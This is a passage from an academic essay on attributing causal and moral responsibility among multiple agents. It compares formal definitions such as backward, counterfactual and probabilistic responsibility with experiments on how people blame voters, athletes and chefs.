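With a hostile Governor, only *g*(both) is 1, so the Board's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and the Governor gets the other half. With a willing Governor, *g*(Board) is also 1. The Board's share is then ½ + ½ = 1, and the Governor's is zero.

These shares distinguish the two Governors, but only if the judge knows what the Governor was planning. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* avoids this by making a general assumption about decision points that play never reached. The optimistic assumption is that agents at those points would have tried to avoid the bad result. The pessimistic assumption is that they would have tried to bring it about, unless they belong to the group under consideration. The paper proves that on the optimistic assumption,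 only points on the actual path can have any responsibility. Applied to w1, the methods give these shares:

| Method | Willing Governor: Board, Governor | Hostile Governor: Board, Governor |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic backward | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Causal backward | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Optimistic | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Pessimistic | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

An optimistic judge in effect treats every waiting agent as willing, and a pessimistic judge treats them all as hostile. Neither judge has to find out what an agent plans, but each will be wrong about some Governors.

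Causal backward responsibility also applies to people who do nothing. In another example from Baier and colleagues, three accident victims each need a helper, and four bystanders arrive one after another. The first helps, the other three don't, and at least one victim dies. If those three would never have helped, whatever anyone else did, each gets a one-third share of the responsibility, because any two of them could have saved the remaining two victims.

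Suppose instead that the fourth bystander would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved everyone by setting an example, and so could the second and fourth acting together. The third bystander's share rises to two thirds, and the others' shares fall to one sixth each. This reflects the third's influence, but he may not have known that anyone would follow him. It also seems generous to halve the fourth bystander's share because he was waiting for someone else to go first.

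### Agents who respond to what others do

Baier and colleagues prove that their notion of causation matches the but-for test when we turn a causal model into a game. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) extends the connection to Halpern and Pearl's broader definition and separates variables that agents control from those that belong to the environment. In the paper's example, a car's detector signals an obstacle while the driver is distracted, and a driving assistant brakes. Without the signal the assistant would have kept driving, so the signal and the braking both cause the car to avoid a collision.

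Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation can go wrong when one agent responds to another. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) extend actual causation to agents who act over several steps under uncertainty and may each see only part of the situation. They represent chance by hidden variables, which lets them replay a history with the same luck but a different action.

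In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and imagine the antidote in the wine instead, the victim survives. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

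The but-for test gives the wrong result in a second example. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is not yet poisoned. He uses the first. To save the victim, we would have to change what he did on both occasions, so the test counts his *not* poisoning the water the second time as part of the cause of death.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of actions that would all have to change to avoid the result. They compare what each agent knew when it acted with what it would have known in the imagined history where those actions change. An action is part of the cause if this information is the same in both, and otherwise it is only a background condition, or *contingency*. The assassin's first action is therefore the cause, and his second is a contingency. In the bodyguard's case, changing the poisoning alone would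 have saved the victim, so only the poisoning is a cause.

This definition works well for w1. If the Governor is hostile, both the Board's decision and his response would have to change for the prisoner to go free. The Board would have the same information as before, but the Governor would now have received a recommendation. The Board's denial is therefore the cause, and the Governor's response is only a contingency. If he is willing, the denial is the cause by itself, so the Board's denial is the cause whatever the Governor was planning.

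The plan does affect the *degree* of responsibility. Under a measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern, an agent's degree is smaller if more actions would have had to change. The assassin's degree would be 1 if he planned to use only his first chance, but ½ if he kept the second as a backup. Triantafyllou and colleagues ignore an agent's own contingencies, so that having a backup plan doesn't lower the agent's degree. But another agent's contingencies still count, so the Board's degree in w1 is ½ if the Governor is hostile and 1 if he is willing. The Governor's degree is zero in both cases.

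These details can matter a great deal in longer games. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated the card game Goofspiel and corrected the verdicts for the two faults in their examples. The corrections changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112% in total, depending on the measure.

### When the result depends on chance

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) reports that philosophers widely agree that a cause should raise the probability of its effect when chance is involved. Mu and Najib calculate shares of responsibility from such changes in probability. For example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. Neither brakes, so the crash is certain. If it had braked, the first vehicle would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance.

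The vehicles' shares depend on the lowest chance of a crash that remains once some of their choices are fixed:

| Vehicles whose choice not to brake is fixed | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| The first | 0.6 |
| The second | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing the first vehicle's choice raises the chance by 0.48 if we fix it first, and by 0.8 if we fix it second. Its share is the average, 0.64. The second vehicle's share is 0.24, the average of 0.08 and 0.4. The first has the larger share because its brakes would have been more likely to work.

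The shares add up to 0.88, since a 12% chance of a crash was unavoidable. If both vehicles brake and crash anyway, both shares are zero, because the method assigns responsibility for the choice of strategies and not for bad luck.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use probabilities to examine how one action affects later ones. In a simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. They estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of success if, at one step, the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure instead of using mechanical ventilation. About 46% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, a share that the paper divides between them using the Shapley value.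 The rest comes from changes in the patient's condition. An early action can therefore matter largely because of how others would have responded to it.

### Whether omissions are causes

Karimian and colleagues' account seems to excuse people for waiting. Under it, neither the guard who lets a poisoned drink go past him nor the doctor who lets a patient die is causally responsible. A common reply is that omissions can be causes. If a plant died because a gardener failed to water it, it seems strange to say that the gardener had no causal role. The but-for test supports this reply, since the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it.

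Anyone who gives this reply must accept a very large number of causes, because the plant would also have lived if any passer-by had watered it. To single out the gardener, we need to know whose job it was to water the plant. Karimian and colleagues suggest that obligations might similarly explain why a daycare worker is more responsible than other bystanders when a child gets muddy. But if obligations help determine what counts as a cause, we can no longer find the causes just by examining what happened. If obligations matter only for responsibility, the passer-by is still a cause of the plant's death, though a blameless one.

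Someone who denies that omissions are causes has to accept that causal responsibility can depend on paperwork. Suppose a law treated a Governor's silence for 30 days after a recommendation as a refusal. A Governor who signed a refusal would be causally responsible for the application's failure, but one who let the 30 days run out would not. Passive responsibility would cover both Governors, but combined responsibility would cover only the one who signed, even if both wanted the same result and knew how to get it.

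Even if omissions count as causes, the hostile Governor isn't a cause in w1, because he never had an opportunity to grant clemency and so didn't omit to grant it. He has a causal role only if we count his plan itself, as Baier and colleagues do when they hold strategies fixed. But then the Board's share of responsibility depends on something it may know nothing about. If the Governor privately changes his mind before the Board votes, the Board's share for the same denial rises from a half to the whole. If we don't count the plan, we have to accept that a Governor determined to keep the prisoner in prison had no part in causing him to stay there.

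## How people judge those who act early, late or not at all

Arguments about these definitions often appeal to what most people would say. Shi thinks the doctor who waits six days deserves no praise for the cure, and Baier and colleagues say we would hold both assassins responsible whichever bullet arrived first. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on cases with a similar structure, and the results don't fit any of the definitions very well.

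### Punishing the voters

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, let people who lost out in a vote punish the voters. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters voted publicly, one after another, and the majority decided how to share 30 points. An equal split gave everyone 5 points, and an unequal one gave each voter 9 and each receiver 1. One randomly chosen receiver could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the voters. All 72 receivers decided in advance how they would respond to each of the eight possible sequences of votes.

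When the unequal split won, receivers punished the voter who cast the deciding vote for it by deducting 2.12 points on average. That was about two and a half times the 0.86 points they deducted from someone who voted for it after the outcome was settled. They deducted 1.72 from the other voter who helped to form the majority, and 0.15 from people who voted for the equal split.

The table applies two of the definitions to the unequal split:

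| Votes, in order | Points lost by first, second and third voter | Counterfactually responsible | Achievement seeing-to-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 | nobody | second |
| unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 | nobody | second |
| unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 | third | third |
| equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 | second and third | third |

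Under the combined definition, nobody is responsible in any row, because no voter can guarantee at the start that the split will be unequal. The first two rows are therefore responsibility gaps even if we count both counterfactual and combined responsibility. The receivers took away more than four points in each of those two rows.

Achievement seeing-to-it picks out the voter who lost the most in every row, but it doesn't explain why the other member of the majority lost nearly as much. The difference between these two voters is statistically clear only in the last two rows, where the deciding voter went last and could have guaranteed the equal split. Receivers may therefore have cared about both who made the deciding move and who could have prevented the result. Being able to prevent the result seems to have added little by itself. The second voter in the last row could have prevented it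 and lost 1.83 points, while the first voter in the row above couldn't have and lost 1.68.

Parker and colleagues' contributive responsibility better predicts whom the receivers punished in these four rows, since everyone who voted for the unequal split belongs to a pair whose votes were enough to pass it. But it doesn't predict the amounts, and no definition of responsibility for the unequal split can explain the punishment when the equal split won. A third voter who chose the unequal split after two equal votes didn't affect the outcome but still lost 0.92 points. The receivers seem to have punished this voter for what the vote revealed. Across all the sequences, how a person voted explained 24% of the variation in punishment, and whether the person cast the deciding vote explained 12%.

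### The deciding vote and the first vote

In *Blame and praise*, Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with five voters and about 30 receivers in each of three versions. When receivers could only punish, the deciding voter for an unfair split lost 1.52 points, and the two people who had voted for it earlier lost 1.18 and 0.99. When receivers could only reward, they gave the most to the deciding voter for a fair split. When they could do both, they didn't treat the deciding voter differently from the others whose votes had mattered.

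Receivers also differed in ways the averages don't show. Of those who could only punish, 30% punished little or not at all. Most mainly punished voters who could still affect the result, especially the deciding one, and the rest punished anyone who voted unfairly. These groups are small, so their exact sizes don't mean much.

Bhatia's team also tested a measure that divides responsibility according to how much each vote raised the chance of the result, much as Mu and Najib's shares do. If five people in turn vote fair, unfair, fair, unfair and unfair, the three unfair voters get about 29%, 34% and 37% of the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment less well than how each person voted.

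In *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, Kraus (2026) got a different result with three voters. Her 270 participants in Hamburg played six rounds, and receivers responded to the votes actually cast. The first person to vote for a winning unequal split lost 2.30 points on average, while the deciding voter lost 1.82. When the first voter chose the equal split and the other two chose the unequal one, the second voter lost 2.64 and the third 1.58. None of the three definitions gives special importance to the first vote for a result.

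Kraus changed several features of the experiment at once, so we can't tell which caused the difference. She also did not register her hypotheses in advance. But the deciding vote still attracted extra punishment after she allowed for the other motives.

One of Kraus's changes let voters choose by doing nothing. The computer preselected one of the splits, and a voter who did nothing for 30 seconds counted as choosing it, much like a Governor who lets a clemency deadline run out. Earlier studies that she reviews found that people blame harmful omissions less than harmful actions. In her experiment, the preselected split affected how heavily receivers punished deciding voters, but this effect disappeared when she accounted for the other motives.

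The power to propose may affect people's judgments more than the power to block. In laboratory experiments with weighted votes, *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* found that receivers mainly punished the person who could make the proposal and had the most votes. According to Kraus, they did not reliably punish people for having a veto like the one Montana's Board has.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

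The Zurich experiment also contains some evidence about strategic waiting. Bartling and colleagues asked voters to choose a vote for every position and every possible sequence of earlier votes before they learned their own position. Of the 72 voters, 43 always chose the unequal split when they voted last and had the deciding vote. Nine of these 43 (21%) chose the equal split when they voted second and the first voter had chosen the unequal one. They could have decided the outcome in their own favor, but left the decision to the last voter.

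Second voters did better by leaving the decision to the last voter, earning 7.75 points on average, compared with 7.10 for making it themselves. The payoffs imply that about seven in ten last voters then chose the unequal split, and the receivers blamed them for it. When this happened, the second voter lost only 0.07 points. Receivers could not tell a strategic voter from one who sincerely wanted an equal split, just as nobody can tell the hostile Governor from the willing one in w1.

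Unlike the Governor, these nine voters made a visible move that could have led to the result they didn't want. Some may also have been inconsistent rather than strategic. In the five-voter experiment, Bhatia and colleagues looked at people who had chosen the unfair split when deciding alone. When these people voted third or fourth and could settle the vote for that split, they did so only 51% and 59% of the time, respectively. When they voted last and the vote was tied, so nobody was left to take over, they still chose it only 65% of the time. Much of their restraint therefore seems to have been reluctance to cast the deciding vote for the unfair split at all, rather than a plan to let someone else do it.

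Receivers in the Zurich experiment saw the votes but not the complete strategies the experimenters had collected. Showing receivers the strategies would directly test whether people punish voters for plans they never had to carry out.

### Acting after the result is settled

In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked 41 people to judge teams in an invented sport. Three athletes performed in turn, each scoring from 0 to 10 points, and the team qualified if it reached 15. Participants then rated each athlete's credit or blame from 0 to 10.

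When all three athletes got the same score and the first two had already settled the result, participants gave the third 2.79 points less credit for a win than her teammates got on average, and 1.97 points less blame for a loss. This roughly matches the definitions, since she could no longer affect the result.

The definitions match people's judgments much less well when the result was still open. If we treat the scores as choices, an athlete who turns scores of 6 and 6 into a win, or 3 and 3 into a loss, makes the deciding move and could have guaranteed the opposite result. Neither is true of her teammates. She alone is therefore responsible under the achievement and counterfactual definitions, and nobody is responsible under the combined one. But participants gave her slightly less credit than her teammates for a win and about the same blame for a loss.

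Participants also gave the last athlete more credit and less blame for a good performance than for a bad one, even when the result was already certain. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people consider whether the performance would have mattered if the others had done better or worse. A good score shows that the athlete could have helped, but a bad one might only mean that she had stopped trying.

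In a second experiment, 78 people judged athletes who didn't know their teammates' scores. With equal scores, the last athlete now got as much credit and blame as the others, even if the result was already settled. It made no difference whether participants believed the athletes had performed at the same time or one after another. This supports Shi and Naumov's view that the second player in the coin game is responsible. It also suggests that the time between hidden moves may not matter. However, only 22 of the 78 judged athletes who performed in turn, and a sports score reflects skill as well as choice.

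### When nobody could have changed the result alone

Counterfactual and passive responsibility both disappear when several people fail and none of them could have prevented the bad outcome alone. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested in *Finding fault* whether blame disappears too. They described a team of four chefs preparing a meal, with two making starters, one a main dish and one a dessert. The team succeeded if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter were good.

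In the first experiment, 83 students rated a starter chef's blame on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.55 when all four dishes failed, even though no chef could have rescued the meal alone. The average fell to 4.46 if the other starter was good, because a second good starter would have been unnecessary, and was 5.43 if only the main dish was good. A second experiment, with 61 students and a computer game of the same structure, added a case where one player's success would have been enough to win. That player's blame was 6.95 out of 10, compared with 5.75 when everyone failed.

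Zultan and colleagues explain these results by extending Chockler and Halpern's measure of how close a person was to making a difference. Let *n* be the number of other people's results that would have to change before this person's own result decided the outcome. The person's responsibility is then 1/(*n* + 1). If there are several ways to reach such a situation, needing *n*₁, *n*₂, … changes, we replace *n* with

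*N* = 1 / (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + …).

When every dish fails, a starter chef becomes decisive only if both the main dish and the dessert are good. This takes two changes, so her responsibility is 1/3. The main-dish chef becomes decisive if the dessert and either starter are good. This can happen in two ways, each requiring two changes, so *N* = 1 and the responsibility is 1/2. Participants did blame the main-dish and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs.

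Deliberative seeing-to-it also distinguishes them, since a bad main dish or dessert guarantees failure and one bad starter does not. But it gives the starter chefs no responsibility, while participants gave them quite a lot. The new formula predicts that a starter chef's blame should rise when only the main dish is good, but this didn't happen in either experiment. The formula also doesn't cover the order of moves, because these experiments had none.

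### Wanting what one is forced to do

Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided if he did it for his own reasons. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested a related idea with a story about a hijacking. Bill discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, eight hijackers give Bill a pistol and threaten to kill him, Frank and ten other passengers unless he shoots Frank, which he does.

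In one version, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and is glad of the chance. In another, he has forgiven Frank and is horrified. In two further versions, resistance is more realistic because there are only three hijackers, they are distracted, and troops are outside the plane. Seventy-two students in philosophy classes each read one version and rated how far they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death. They held him more responsible if he wanted to kill Frank, and also if he was under less pressure. Across three experiments, Woolfolk and colleagues found that people held someone more responsible for an act he wanted to do, even when the constraints seemed to leave him no other option.

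Once Bill has the pistol, he is in the same position as Jones or Montana's Board, because the hijackers can still kill Frank if Bill refuses. He is therefore responsible for the death under the achievement and combined definitions, but not the counterfactual one. This holds in all four versions, since even the more realistic resistance might fail. None of the three definitions explains why participants distinguished a willing Bill from a reluctant one. The motivational modes of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen can explain this, because they include what an agent intends.

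The story is an imperfect test of Frankfurt's argument because Bill could have refused to shoot, whereas Black leaves Jones no alternative. Some participants may also have thought that Bill was right to shoot, since eleven more people would have died if he had refused. *Frankfurt and the folk* (2011) reports two studies that used scenarios modelled on Frankfurt's and found evidence against two popular principles under which responsibility requires some kind of alternative. If people also hold Jones responsible when a perfect device has made Smith's death certain, their judgement conflicts with the combined definition as well as the counterfactual one.

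### Should common judgement decide?

Some philosophers deny that intuitive judgements have ever served as evidence in philosophy. If they are right, surveys about Jones are irrelevant. Ota (2021) thinks this view is false if taken literally. But Frankfurt gave an argument as well as an example, and one can assess his claim that an unused backup is irrelevant without counting how many people agree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* also points out that many plausible common-sense assumptions turn out to be wrong.

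Still, anyone who defends a definition because its verdicts sound right should care whether they sound right to other people. On this test, the combined definition has a serious problem with majority votes. It implies that no member of a committee of three or more with equal votes is ever responsible for seeing to the result, and the receivers in the voting experiments plainly disagreed.

In the definition's defense, the receivers had just lost money, so some of their punishment may have expressed anger rather than a judgment about responsibility. But the people who judged the athletes and chefs had lost nothing, and they also divided credit and blame among several people. A better defense is that the definition measures something narrower than ordinary responsibility, which is whether one agent secured a result without depending on anyone else. It can be useful for that, but then a verdict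 that nobody is responsible doesn't mean that nobody deserves blame.

The experiments are less useful for choosing a replacement. Receivers disagreed about whom to punish, and when Kraus changed the procedure, the order of blame between the first and deciding voters reversed. A court or someone designing a committee needs a more stable rule. Most participants were also students, and many were judging small sums of money or invented games.

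The most relevant result for the waiting Governor may be that people punished voters whose votes for the unequal split changed nothing. This suggests that many people would blame the hostile Governor in w1 if they learned what he had planned. But those voters had cast a vote, so a critic of strategic seeing-to-it could accept the result and still insist that responsibility requires an act.
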